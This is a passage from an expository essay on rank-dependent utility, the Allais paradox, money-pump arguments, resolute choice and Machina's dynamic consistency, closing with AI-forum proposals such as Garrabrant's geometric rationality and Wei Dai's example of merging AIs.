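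The economist John Quiggin gave the first axiomatic version of rank-dependent utility in 1982. His axioms allow any increasing utility function but imply that the weighting function r satisfies r(1/2) = 1/2, which excludes r(p) = p². Later axiomatizations dropped that restriction.

Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 treats utility as linear in money, so r alone expresses the agent's attitude to risk. Yaari kept a form of independence but applied it to payments instead of probabilities. If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it must still prefer it after each ticket's payment in both gambles is averaged with the same ticket's payment in a third gamble, provided the order of the tickets by payment is the same in all three. With linear utility, r(p) = p² no longer produces the Allais pattern, because B scores 1.02 and A scores 1. With r(p) = p³, B scores 0.974 and the agent picks A and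 D.

Quiggin and Yaari took probabilities as given. Buchak's theorem, like Savage's, derives them from preferences between acts. It also derives a unique r and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) describe the result as formally equivalent to Quiggin's theory, with the agent's own probabilities in place of objective ones.

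### A plan the agent will not carry out

The agent with r(p) = p² behaves consistently in the decision tree that trapped the agent with the square-root V. It plans to take the gamble E, because D beats C, and when it gets to the choice it still prefers E. Its plans break down if the 89% branch pays a million instead of nothing:

```
start ─┬─ 89%: $1 million
       └─ 11%: choice ─┬─ $1 million for certain
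                       └─ E (10/11: $5 million; 1/11: nothing)
```

| Option | Value at the start | Value on reaching the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take the million | 1 (lottery A) | 1 |
| Take E | 0.983 (lottery B) | 1.074 |

At the start, the agent plans to take the million. If it reaches the choice and applies the same rule to what remains, it takes E. Its utilities haven't changed, and it has learned nothing about whether E will pay.

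The chance of the top prize has changed. Seen from the start, E adds a 10% chance of the improvement from $1 million to $5 million, which r reduces to 1%, so the improvement adds only 0.003, less than the 0.020 the agent loses because it is no longer certain of the million. When the agent reaches the choice, the chance of the top prize is 91%, which r reduces only to 83%. The improvement now adds 0.248, more than the 0.174 the agent loses from the risk of getting nothing.

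A sophisticated agent, which foresees its later choice, would pay up to about $16,900 at the start to avoid being offered E. The money pump that exploits other reversals therefore works on it too, even if it starts with a sure $1 million and has only an 11% chance of being offered E.

### Why a dislike of mixtures doesn't help

This loss may seem to conflict with Green's theorem, which protects agents with quasiconvex preferences if they start from a sure sum, because the agent's preferences are quasiconvex, as they are for any convex r. When an agent mixes two lotteries half and half, its chance of reaching any given level is the average of the two original chances. For a convex r, the r of an average is never more than the average of the r's. Each improvement therefore gets no more weight in the mixture than it gets on average in the two lotteries, so V of the mixture cannot exceed the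 average of their V's, and the agent never gains by randomizing between them. The same holds for unequal mixtures. For example, the agent finds an 87.7% chance of $5 million as good as a sure million, but values a coin toss between the two at only 0.939.

Green's guarantee covers agents that never look ahead. If the agent with the sure million naively waits for the offer and accepts E, it ends up with lottery B, which isn't plainly worse than a million because it might pay five million. If the agent instead foresees the offer, it pays the fee and ends up with less than it started with, whatever happens. Quasiconvexity concerns how the agent ranks whole lotteries at one time, so it can't ensure that the agent will rank the remaining parts the same way later.

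Wang and Wu (2024) prove the converse in *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions*. If r is continuous and there are at least three outcomes of different value, preferences are quasiconvex only if r is convex. In the exceptions, r has jumps, as it does for a rule that judges every lottery by its median outcome. The same proof with the signs reversed shows that preferences are quasiconcave only if r is concave.

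These two results together explain why a rank-dependent agent can satisfy betweenness only by maximizing expected utility. Betweenness requires r to be both convex and concave, so r must be a straight line, and the only straight line from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 is r(p) = p. The probability triangle gives another way to see this when r is smooth. If x is the chance of the worst outcome and y the chance of the best, an indifference curve has the slope

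[r′(1−x) / r′(y)] × [(u₂ − u₁) / (u₃ − u₂)].

Along the sloping edge of the triangle, where the middle outcome has zero probability, 1 − x equals y and the first factor is 1. All the curves therefore meet that edge at the same angle, as Chew and Epstein note. Under betweenness the curves are also straight, so they are parallel.

The two families can agree on lotteries with only two outcomes, where Gul's disappointment-averse agent behaves exactly like a rank-dependent one with r(p) = p / (1 + β(1 − p)). The two rules can differ only on lotteries with three or more outcomes. With β = 3, Gul's rule gives B a value of 0.990, and the rank-dependent rule with the matching r gives it 0.969. The choice between the families also matters to philosophers, because *Rational risk‐aversion* defends weighted utility, a betweenness theory, as an account of how a rational agent may avoid risk.

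### From describing people to defending them

Psychologists and economists mostly use rank dependence to describe behaviour, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did in cumulative prospect theory in 1992. The weighting functions that fit people's choices usually exaggerate small chances of both the best and the worst outcomes. Such an r is concave in one part and convex in another, so preferences based on it are not quasiconvex. By Green's theorem, an outsider could therefore exploit them from some sure starting sum, but this doesn't count against the model as a description of behaviour.

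Buchak's claim is about what rationality permits, so evidence about behaviour can't settle it. Ahmed illustrates the difference between how people choose and how they should choose with transitivity, which people plausibly violate but which is much easier to defend as a requirement of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four main challenges to expected utility as a standard for rational preference, alongside infinite value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities.

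Buchak grants that maximizing expected utility is rational but denies that it is required. In *Risk and Rationality*, she says a theory of means and ends should allow for "global" properties of an action, such as how bad its worst possible result is, as well as utilities and probabilities. Someone may care more about improving the worst case than the best case, or the other way round, and the risk function r represents this trade-off.

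Suppose a rescuer to whom every life matters equally can either save 50 people for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving 100 or none. If utility is linear in lives saved, expected utility theory requires indifference. It allows a preference for the sure rescue only if the second 50 lives are worth less than the first. With r(p) = p², the rescuer can value all the lives equally and still prefer the sure rescue, which scores 50 against the gamble's 25, because of an attitude to the gamble as a whole.

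The example makes a plausible case for distinguishing the value of outcomes from caution. The rule also meets a minimal requirement for pursuing ends, because r is increasing and so shifting probability to a better outcome always raises V. But the example doesn't show why an agent should keep applying the same r when one gamble leads to another, and the main objections all concern that question.

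The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to someone who picks A and D: rejecting expected utility, calling the choices irrational, or redescribing the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects expected utility. Richard Pettigrew defends a version of the third response, on which expected utility can capture the preferences of a risk-weighted agent, while Rachael Briggs objects that such an agent loses a useful way to simplify its decisions. Buchak rejects both arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. But some loss of simplicity is unavoidable, because an expected-utility maximizer choosing between A and B can ignore tickets 12–100, whereas a risk-weighted agent has to know what they pay in order to rank the other results.

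### Many small gambles

Thoma (2019) argues in *Risk aversion and the long run* that the theory scarcely differs from expected utility once we consider more than one choice. We can easily calculate this with a bet from Pettigrew's (2025) *Choosing from a point of view*. A bookmaker charges £1 for a ticket that pays £3 if a tennis player wins her match. Suppose the agent gives the player an even chance of winning, values each pound equally, and has r(p) = p². The bet either gains £2 or loses £1, so its expected value is £0.50. Its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the agent refuses it.

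Now suppose the agent can take a series of such bets on independent matches and evaluates the series as a single gamble:

| Number of bets | Expected value | Risk-weighted value | Risk-weighted value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.063 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.36 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 41.5 | 0.415 |

The agent refuses one or two bets but accepts three or more. As the number of bets grows, wins and losses increasingly cancel out, so the value per bet approaches the expected £0.50. Thoma says common assumptions about choice over time imply that rational agents are guided by their attitude to extended courses of action. If so, most everyday decisions belong to a long series of this kind, and risk-weighted choices will be close to those that maximise expected utility.

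A defender could reply that the agent may treat each bet separately. Thoma answers that the theory then no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk, because the agent's choices depend on how it divides up its decisions. Treating bets separately can also lose the agent a sure profit. In Pettigrew's example, a second bookmaker also charges £1, for a ticket that pays £3 if the same player loses. The agent would refuse each bet taken alone, but if it looks ahead it buys both, because together they guarantee a profit of £1.

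The calculation in the table, however, assumes that the matches are independent. If all 100 bets were on the same match, the agent would value them at −£25 and refuse them all. Wins and losses also don't cancel out when one decision is much larger than the rest, as a choice about $5 million would be for most people. Thoma's argument therefore leaves little room for special caution about small, unrelated risks, but much more for caution about large or correlated ones.

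Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, raise a related problem about the Allais choices. A million dollars is not a final outcome, since the winner's life could still go well or badly. Buchak's theory is supposed to apply to final outcomes, which Thoma and Weisberg call the grand world, but the examples in its favour describe only the prizes. They find that the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking on one natural way of filling in what happens after the prizes.

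A rough calculation shows how sensitive the Allais pattern is to uncertainty about final outcomes. If each prize is replaced with a bell-shaped spread of final utilities around its old value, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and r(p) = p², then A is worth 0.831 and B 0.837, while C is worth −0.124 and D −0.126. The agent now picks B and C, the reverse of the pattern that the theory was meant to permit. One reason is that A no longer guarantees a particular result, so choosing B no longer means giving up a certainty for a 1% risk of nothing. With a much smaller spread, the agent still picks A and D. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defends the theory's treatment of these preferences. The formula does permit them, but whether a given r produces them depends on how uncertain life after the prize would be, which the usual presentation of the choices leaves out.

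### Planning and doing

The philosopher Brian Weatherson objects to the plan reversal. He considers problems in which the agent has only one real choice, like the tree above, and argues that the right plan and the right choice must match in such problems. If the right plan is to take the million if the choice arises, then taking the million must also be right once the agent has the choice. Weatherson concludes that r must be linear.

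The derivation is short if we consider only two kinds of decision tree. In both, the agent reaches a choice with probability a. If it does, it picks either a middling prize for certain or a gamble that gives the best prize with probability q and the worst otherwise.

1. Suppose the agent gets the worst prize if it doesn't reach the choice. Its plan and its later choice agree, whatever the utility of the middling prize, only if r(aq) = r(a) × r(q). For all values of a and q, this allows only powers such as p² or p³.
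2. Suppose it gets the best prize if it doesn't reach the choice. Let s(x) = 1 − r(1 − x), which is the weight that an improvement loses when the agent has a chance x of missing it. Agreement now requires s(a(1 − q)) = s(a) × s(1 − q), so s must be a power too.
3. If r(p) = pᵏ, then s(x) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ, and this is a power of x only when k = 1. So r(p) = p.

The agent with r(p) = p² meets the first requirement, so it carried out its plan in the tree where the 89% branch paid nothing. It fails the second because its s(x) is 2x − x².

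For rank-dependent agents, Weatherson's principle is as strong as independence. It appeals because it treats "what should I do if I get there?" and "I am there, so what should I do?" as the same question. A defender of Buchak can deny that they are the same, because the minimum of the whole lottery may matter to the first question but not to the second. Weatherson accepts that violating the principle doesn't lead to a sure loss. The objection is that the agent is inconsistent, but it gives someone who already cares about whole gambles little reason to agree.

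### A rule that recommends another rule

Pettigrew and colleagues try to avoid a clash of intuitions about consistency by asking whether a decision theory would recommend itself. Suppose an agent doesn't know which decision it will face and has to leave instructions for its stockbroker. A picking strategy is a set of instructions that specifies a choice for every possible decision. The agent can evaluate each strategy by the rule it uses for any other gamble, since each strategy determines how probable each outcome is.

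Their example turns the tree above into a choice between two investments, with prizes in pounds. Safe pays the sure million, and Risky is the gamble E, which pays nothing if a company goes bust. The agent with r(p) = p² would pick Risky for itself but would tell the stockbroker to pick Safe, because the strategies of picking Risky and picking Safe have the same chances and prizes as B and A respectively. Pettigrew and colleagues call such a theory self-undermining because it forbids the strategy of choosing as it recommends.

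A theory that favours Safe in the isolated choice has the same problem if it also endorses the Allais preferences. If the agent gets nothing, instead of £1 million, when it isn't offered the investments, the strategies correspond to C and D. The agent then wants the stockbroker to pick Risky, although it would pick Safe itself. If it is indifferent between the investments, adding £1 to each of Risky's payoffs should make it prefer Risky without making it prefer B to A. Such a conflict arises whenever a preference between two options reverses once both are mixed with a third. It never arises under expected utility, provided that the choice of strategy doesn't affect which decisions arise or how likely each result is.

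The case does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent or charging it a fee. It also differs from familiar reasons for restricting one's own future choices. Ulysses has himself bound to the mast because the Sirens will corrupt his judgement, whereas this agent expects to keep its values, form its beliefs properly and apply its theory without error.

One defence of risk-weighted choice is that the theory covers only ordinary choices, not choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as universal. The choice between strategies has an exact counterpart among ordinary gambles, so a theory based only on probabilities and utilities must evaluate the two in the same way.

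Another defence changes the agent's beliefs instead of its choice rule. If the agent revised its probabilities suitably on learning which decision it faced, it would choose what the best strategy prescribes. In the example, it would have to raise the probability that the company goes bust from 9.1% to above 12.3%. But being offered the investments is no evidence about the company, and Pettigrew and colleagues consider this a significant difficulty that the defence has to accept.

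A more promising reply is that the example is contrived. Few people face an 11% chance of exactly this choice and a sure million otherwise. In response, the three authors calculated which exponent an agent would prefer to use when it is uncertain which of a wide range of decisions it will face. Each decision has two states of the world and two options, with utilities drawn independently from one of 25 standard distributions. They set r(p) to powers of p with exponents from 0.5 to 2, excluding 1, which gives expected utility. In every case the agent would prefer a slightly different exponent from its own. An agent with r(p) = p², for instance, would want to hand its decisions to a proxy with a different attitude to risk.

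These calculations are some evidence that the problem doesn't depend on Allais's particular numbers, but they cover only one family of functions in very simple settings and don't prove a general theorem. No such theorem could hold for every kind of uncertainty, because an agent that is sure which decision it will face always approves of its own choice.

The objection also assumes that the agent applies its rule again when it reaches a decision. A resolute agent would apply the rule only to the strategies, and would take Safe when the offer came.

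## The view that an agent should be judged by its whole plan

In Weatherson's and Pettigrew's arguments, and in money pumps, the agent reapplies its rule at each choice to whatever remains of the decision tree. Some defenders of preferences that violate independence reply that an agent has no reason to do this. They hold that the agent should evaluate the lottery that each complete plan yields from the start, and that a later choice is right if it belongs to the best plan.

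Lotito shows that an agent that makes the Allais choices must violate at least one of three conditions: reduction of compound lotteries, dynamic consistency or separability. A naive agent violates dynamic consistency. On Lotito's analysis, a sophisticated agent violates reduction, because it ranks D above C as one-stage lotteries but ends up with C in the equivalent decision tree. Those who judge an agent by its whole plan keep reduction and dynamic consistency and reject separability.

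### Risk already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that the standard argument from inconsistency assumes its conclusion. The argument shows that an agent is inconsistent only if the agent treats the rest of the tree as a new tree. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, Machina calls this assumption "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that such agents reject. If an agent's ranking of two gambles depends on what else the lottery contains, the agent need not stop caring about the rest of the lottery once chance has settled it. Machina describes a risk that the agent ran but that came to nothing as "consumed", much like a meal, and holds that it still counts after it is over.

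This becomes a formula if the agent keeps the risks it has run in the calculation. Suppose it had a chance of 1 − α of getting r, and r didn't happen. It then ranks a remaining option Z by

V(αZ + (1−α)r).

The agent with the square-root V therefore still compares C with D after it has escaped the 89% chance of nothing, and it takes E as planned. In any tree it foresees, the agent ranks the continuations at a later point just as it ranked the plans containing them at the start, so it never wants to abandon the plan it ranked best.

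In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it outright to either child. Suppose Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin could argue that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she applied her preferences afresh after every toss, she would have to agree each time, and neither child would ever get the treat.

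Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain her preference by saying that a 50% chance of something can be worth more than half as much as the thing itself. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of the square roots of the two children's chances. Giving the treat to one child outright scores 1, and a single toss scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. A plan to toss again after heads would give Abigail a 25% chance and Benjamin a 75% chance, which scores only about 1.37. A mother who judges the whole plan therefore tosses once and, if Benjamin loses, can tell him that he has had his chance.

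*Money-Pump Arguments* explains the example differently. It treats Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly as different outcomes, so the mother's preference no longer depends on branches she can't reach. This is persuasive for fairness, which people commonly regard as part of the outcome. It's harder to say what a past risk of winning nothing adds to a million dollars. The example therefore shows that someone can sensibly refuse to toss again, but it supports the agent with the square-root V only if a risk of losing money matters in the way a child's lost chance does.

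### Overriding a preference or having a different one

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice most fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In Lotito's account, McClennen distinguishes several ways to evaluate the options that remain at a later point in a decision tree. The agent can treat them as continuations of plans it assessed at the start, or as a new problem with no past. Separability requires the agent to judge the options as it would in the new problem, whereas resolute choice has the agent follow its initial assessment.

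The two models lead to the same choices in a tree that the agent foresees, and Lotito treats them as substantially equivalent, but they describe agents with different preferences. At the second choice in the Allais tree, the resolute agent with the square-root V prefers the million but takes E, whereas Machina's agent prefers E.

The difference matters when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. Suppose each agent has escaped the 89% chance of nothing, and someone unexpectedly offers a sure prize in exchange for E. Machina's agent can evaluate the offer in light of the risks it has run, and it accepts only if the prize has a utility above 1.134. The resolute agent has no instruction for this case. If it falls back on its present preferences, it accepts any prize with a utility above 0.880. The resolute agent also has to remember only what it decided, while Machina's agent has to remember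 which risks it ran, including the prizes it might have won.

### What a complete plan guarantees

Neither agent can be money-pumped if it knows what is coming. The proof is only a few lines long.

Suppose the decision tree is finite, the agent knows all of it in advance, and the chance events don't depend on what the agent plans. A state is one complete way the chance events could turn out, so each plan has exactly one outcome in each state. The agent ranks plans by a rule that places one plan above another whenever the first does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. It picks a plan that no available plan outranks and carries it out.

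1. Refusing every trade is one of the available plans.
2. Suppose the chosen plan left the agent worse off in every state than refusing every trade.
3. Refusing would then do better in every state, so the agent's rule would rank it above the chosen plan.
4. No available plan outranks the chosen one, so the supposition is false.

The argument does not use independence, betweenness or any particular formula for V. It also works if we replace "refusing every trade" with any other plan in the tree. If the rule also favours stochastically dominating lotteries, the agent avoids the kind of loss that Green studied, where it ends up with a plainly worse lottery. That is why the resolute agent paid nothing in Gustafsson's scheme with the cancelled offer.

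The condition on the rule excludes some agents. The V that peaks at a 60% chance of a million fails it, since an agent with that V would throw away a sure million. The mother also fails it if we describe outcomes only by who gets the treat and what she pays. She would pay a small fee to toss the coin, and however it landed she would be worse off than if she had given Abigail the treat and paid nothing. An agent can meet the condition and still be absurdly timid, because the guarantee rules out one kind of mistake but allows almost every attitude to risk.

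### Surprises, and plans without a clear beginning

That proof depends largely on the agent's foresight. Take the scheme in which the agent pays $10,000 to swap C for D and later gets the chance to pay $100,000 to swap E for the million. A resolute agent that knows about the second offer from the start plans to refuse it. If the offer comes as a surprise and the agent decides by its present preferences, it accepts and ends up poorer in every state than if it had kept C.

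Machina's agent would refuse that offer, but it is still vulnerable to other surprises. One example is the agent that likes mixtures. Its V adds 0.3 × √(chance of $5 million) to expected utility, and it finds a 59.2% chance of $5 million exactly as good as a sure $1 million.

1. It owns $1 million when someone tosses a coin that seems to have no bearing on anything. After heads, a stranger offers the 59.2% gamble for the million and a fee of $10,000. The agent believes that after tails it would have kept the million, so accepting gives it a mixture, and it accepts.
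2. The stranger tosses again and, after heads, offers to take the gamble back for the million less another $10,000. The agent believes that it would have kept the gamble after tails. Accepting raises the overall chance of the million from 50% to 75%, which it likes even better, so it accepts again.
3. The stranger makes the same offers however the coins land. The agent always finishes with $980,000.

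A more suspicious agent would guess that the offers don't depend on the coins, and would plan accordingly. Gustafsson wouldn't count the loss as a sign of irrationality, because a rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. But a series of surprises can't leave an expected-utility maximizer worse off in every state than refusing would, because each trade it accepts raises its expected utility from that point on, and these gains add up across branches. This advantage of independence, which resolve doesn't provide, matters most for an agent that can't list in advance the situations it will meet.

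The other difficulty is deciding where the plan begins. As Thoma's argument about long series of gambles shows, the agent with r(p) = p² refuses a single £1 tennis bet, but adding the same bet to 99 independent ones raises the value of the series by about £0.46. Whether the agent should take today's bet depends on whether its plan started this morning or 99 bets ago. On the resolute view, any gamble the agent expects to face is also relevant to the present one.

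V doesn't specify when the plan begins. A person's plan might begin this morning, at adulthood, or at birth. An artificial agent's could begin at the start of a task, at its release, or when its designers settled its goals. This question doesn't arise for an expected-utility maximizer with fixed utilities over final outcomes, since it chooses the same way wherever the plan begins.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

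A resolute agent that reaches the second choice in the Allais tree either still prefers the million or no longer does. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds both possibilities unacceptable.

If it still prefers the million, it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about. The agent might answer that it benefited from the plan, since it would otherwise have had to settle for the ticket S. Gustafsson grants that this was a reason to adopt the plan but denies that it is a reason to follow it now. The alternative to E is now a million dollars rather than S, and the agent would rather have the million.

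If it now prefers E, it has changed its preferences to avoid a loss, so the original preferences look irrational after all. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". He adds that the ability to revise one's preferences is an extra option missing from the original tree. If we add that option, we can also attach a penalty large enough that the agent would rather not use it.

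A third possibility is that the agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not being exploited. Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan gives no reason to follow it, and that an opportunity the agent can no longer take is a sunk cost. He places Machina in this group, which is only partly fair, because Machina's agent doesn't value its plan for its own sake. It ranks whole lotteries by the same function V throughout, so it never revises its ranking or chooses what it likes less. The dilemma therefore doesn't apply to it, and the case against it rests on the claim that an agent shouldn't care about risks that are over. Gustafsson concedes that restrictions like this go beyond a purely formal theory of choice, and Machina can reasonably reply that this one is separability restated as a rule about what to care about.

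*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends an agent that acts against its preference. The argument depends on which of the agent's attitudes determine its ends. If its attitudes to lotteries do, then its preference between the lotteries still open to it supports taking the million, while its preference between the lotteries available at the start supports E. Each of these preferences supports one of Hammond's requirements and undermines the other, so neither gives the agent a reason to satisfy both.

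The other view is that only attitudes to outcomes determine an agent's ends. On this view, paying to prevent a later offer is a real failure, because it leaves the agent with less whatever happens. But preferring the million to E is only one of several acceptable ways to pursue money, so an agent can act against that preference without acting against its ends. The paper's example is a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and can trade 40 of them for an even chance of 100. Wanting only cookies doesn't settle whether it should trade, so either choice is acceptable.

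I find no gap in that reply as an answer to the charge of irrationality, but it weakens resolute choice as well.

If preferences between lotteries have so little authority at the second choice, they have little at the start too. The agent then only has to avoid plans that are worse in every state or wildly reckless, and need not carry out the plan that V ranks highest. The defence also doesn't help someone who faces temptation, like the person in Hammond's drug example, because that person's preference between the outcomes themselves changes.

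### Agents built to execute a plan

Some of these objections are weaker when the agent is a machine. Gustafsson considers a version of resolute choice on which adopting a plan removes the ability to deviate, and rejects it partly because people can still break their plans. A program can compute a plan once, store it, and then look up what to do. It does not later compare E with the million, so there is no preference for it to override.

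Gustafsson's other reply is that binding oneself to a plan is a further option, like having oneself tied to a mast, and that an exploiter could make it expensive. This assumes that the agent starts out unbound. If designers build a system to execute plans, nobody can charge it for that ability. One can still say that such a system has escaped the second choice instead of making it rationally, but this makes no difference to predicting whether it will lose money.

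Even if the agent has revised its preferences, as the objection claims, it still doesn't maximize expected utility. Suppose designers give a system new preferences at each later point, so that it always wants to continue with its plan. Its choices between whole plans still follow the original V, so it picks A over B and D over C, which violates independence.

The practical obstacles are more serious. If chance can lead to any of 20 situations, each with a choice between two options, there are about a million complete plans. An expected-utility maximizer can settle the 20 choices one at a time, while an agent with an arbitrary V may have to compare all the plans. No system can store an instruction for everything that might happen in an open-ended environment, so at some point it has to plan again. If it then applies V afresh, it risks the losses that the original plan avoided. To avoid them,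 it needs something like Machina's formula and a record of the risks it has run. Updateless agents, which choose a whole policy from the standpoint they had before observing anything, face a related design problem.

### After an unlikely event

If an agent follows Machina's formula and has smooth preferences, those preferences come arbitrarily close to expected-utility preferences after a sufficiently unlikely event. Border and Segal (1994) proved this in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*.

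The reason is that a smooth V is nearly linear close to any given lottery, which is the fact Machina used in 1982. Suppose the agent reaches a choice that had only a small probability α, and would otherwise have received r. Whatever it chooses now changes the original lottery only slightly. Let uᵣ(x) be the rate at which V rises as probability moves from r to the outcome x. Then

V(αZ + (1−α)r) ≈ V(r) + α × Σ Z(x) uᵣ(x).

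V(r) and α are the same for every option, so the agent ranks the options by the sum, which is an expected utility. The function uᵣ serves as the utility function, and it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

The square-root V is smooth wherever there is already some chance of receiving nothing, so it can illustrate the theorem. In the table, the agent would have received nothing if it hadn't reached the choice.

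| Initial chance of reaching the choice | Utility a sure prize needs to match E | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.880 | A |
| 50% | 1.119 | B |
| 11% | 1.134 | B |
| 1% | 1.136 | B |

In the limit, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximizer that assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $1 million and 1.2 to $5 million. It chooses B over A and D over C because the utility of $5 million exceeds 1.1. The Allais pattern disappears once the agent has survived a risk of only about 6% of winning nothing.

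The approximation requires V to be smooth. If the other branch pays a sure million, the square-root V has an infinitely steep slope there, because even the smallest risk of getting nothing lowers V sharply. The agent then becomes more cautious as the choice becomes less likely, and below an initial chance of about 6.5% it prefers a single dollar to E. The approximation is also uninformative unless the rates uᵣ differ between outcomes. With r(p) = p² and nothing on the other branch, the rates are all zero, and the agent ranks its options exactly as it would have without the earlier risk, however unlikely the choice was.

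Any detailed history is unlikely. Any exact sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and an agent that has acted in the world for years has reached a far less likely situation. If its plan goes back to the beginning and its preferences are smooth, it should now make nearly every choice as an expected-utility maximizer would, even when the stakes are enormous. An observer who tested it on gambles today might find no violation of independence. But its utilities would depend on everything that could have happened to it and didn't, so two agents with the same V and different pasts could differ in how cautious they are. An agent that starts a new plan with every task has no such long history and keeps its original attitude to risk.

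Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, avoided the convergence to expected utility by giving each point in the tree its own preferences, which still satisfy dynamic consistency and the reduction of compound lotteries. Machina's formula fixes the agent's entire ranking at a later point, but dynamic consistency requires only that nothing else in the tree should then look better to the agent than continuing with the plan. This restricts how the agent compares other options with the planned one, but not how it compares those options with each other. One indifference curve has to be straight, but the others can have any shape. The planned option serves as a reference point, against which the agent judges gains and losses.

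In a decision tree that the agent foresaw, this freedom doesn't change its behavior, because the planned option is still available and the agent takes it. The freedom matters when the plan fails or an unexpected better offer appears. An agent of Segal's kind with a long history could then violate independence as clearly as it did at the start, whereas one that follows Machina's formula would still choose almost exactly like an expected-utility maximizer.

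## Geometric averaging, updatelessness and other proposals from AI decision theory

AI researchers have proposed their own rules to replace expected utility, mostly in forum posts and largely apart from the economics literature. Like Machina's, most of these rules evaluate an agent's whole plan. But they address other problems, such as how to be fair to several parties or how to act when someone can predict one's choices. Only some of them violate independence.

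### Multiplying expected utilities

In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed geometric rationality, a rule for an agent that has several utility functions. These may belong to different people or to different parts of one mind. Each function runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If Eᵢ(p) is the expected utility of lottery p according to the i-th function, the lottery's value is

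V(p) = E₁(p)^w₁ × E₂(p)^w₂ × …

This reduces to expected utility when there is only one utility function, but an agent with two may want to randomize. Suppose Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and each assigns utility 1 to their preferred city and 0 to the other. If their utilities have equal weight, either city scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A fair coin gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the couple strictly prefers it. These preferences are quasiconcave and violate both betweenness and independence. If the couple decided afresh after every toss, they would keep tossing forever, as in the example of the mother with one treat.

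The product comes from John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems. It doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. If all of Bob's utilities double, every option's score rises by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

Garrabrant's example against independence adds a third place to live. Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would love it there, but Alice likes it no more than Boston. If the job falls through, they will move to Atlanta or Boston. The utilities below are one set that fits this story.

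| Option | Bob | Alice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.245 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.316 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.479 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.424 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta. But when each is mixed with the same 80% chance of California, they prefer the plan with Atlanta, because Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants. Gustafsson's money pump exploits this kind of reversal. Garrabrant answers that if the job falls through, the couple won't pay to switch to Boston, because they still take into account the chance Bob had. Machina's agent avoids the money pump in the same way.

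One objection is that the outcomes are described too coarsely. Moving to Atlanta after Bob has missed out on California could count as a different outcome from simply moving to Atlanta, and the couple could give it a higher utility. This works for any fixed probability of the job, but with the utilities above, the couple plans on Boston if that probability is below 1/9 and on Atlanta if it is higher, so the outcome would have to include how likely the job had been.

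Another objection is that the couple isn't an agent with preferences. Alice and Bob each maximize expected utility, and the coin is part of a contract between them. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, described a similar problem for two AIs, one of which wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and the other at least 60% into staples. If they merged into an AI that maximized the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Dai concluded that the two might agree to merge only into an AI that doesn't maximize expected utility. Another commenter replied that they could toss a coin they both trust and build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. That AI would satisfy independence, even though the rule that led them to toss the coin violates it.

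John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if two people and the couple they form all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the couple never goes against a preference that both people share, then the couple must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Anyone who prefers the product must therefore deny that the couple has to satisfy the axioms. The product also depends on where each person's utility scale starts. If we subtract 0.2 from all of Alice's utilities, Boston scores 0 and Atlanta 0.2, so the couple now prefers Atlanta, although neither person's preferences have changed. A sum would rank the cities the same way before and after.

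*Geometric exploration, arithmetic exploitation* applies the geometric mean to a single agent that is unsure which hypothesis about the world is true. For each hypothesis, there is an action that is best if that hypothesis is true. The agent chooses probabilities for its actions that maximize the geometric mean, across hypotheses weighted by their probabilities, of the chance that it takes the hypothesis's best action. It does this by acting on each hypothesis with a probability equal to the hypothesis's own. If one is 70% likely and the other 30%, the agent acts on them 70% and 30% of the time, which gives a geometric mean of 0.54, compared with 0 for always acting on the likelier one.

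This rule keeps the agent exploring, and it prevents an improbable hypothesis from dominating the agent's decisions just because the payoff would be enormous if it were true. But it makes the agent wrong more often. If a different action is best under each hypothesis, the agent chooses the right one only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always acted on the likelier hypothesis. Fairness can justify that loss of accuracy when the parties are people, but ignoring a false hypothesis does it no harm.

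### Caring about what did not happen

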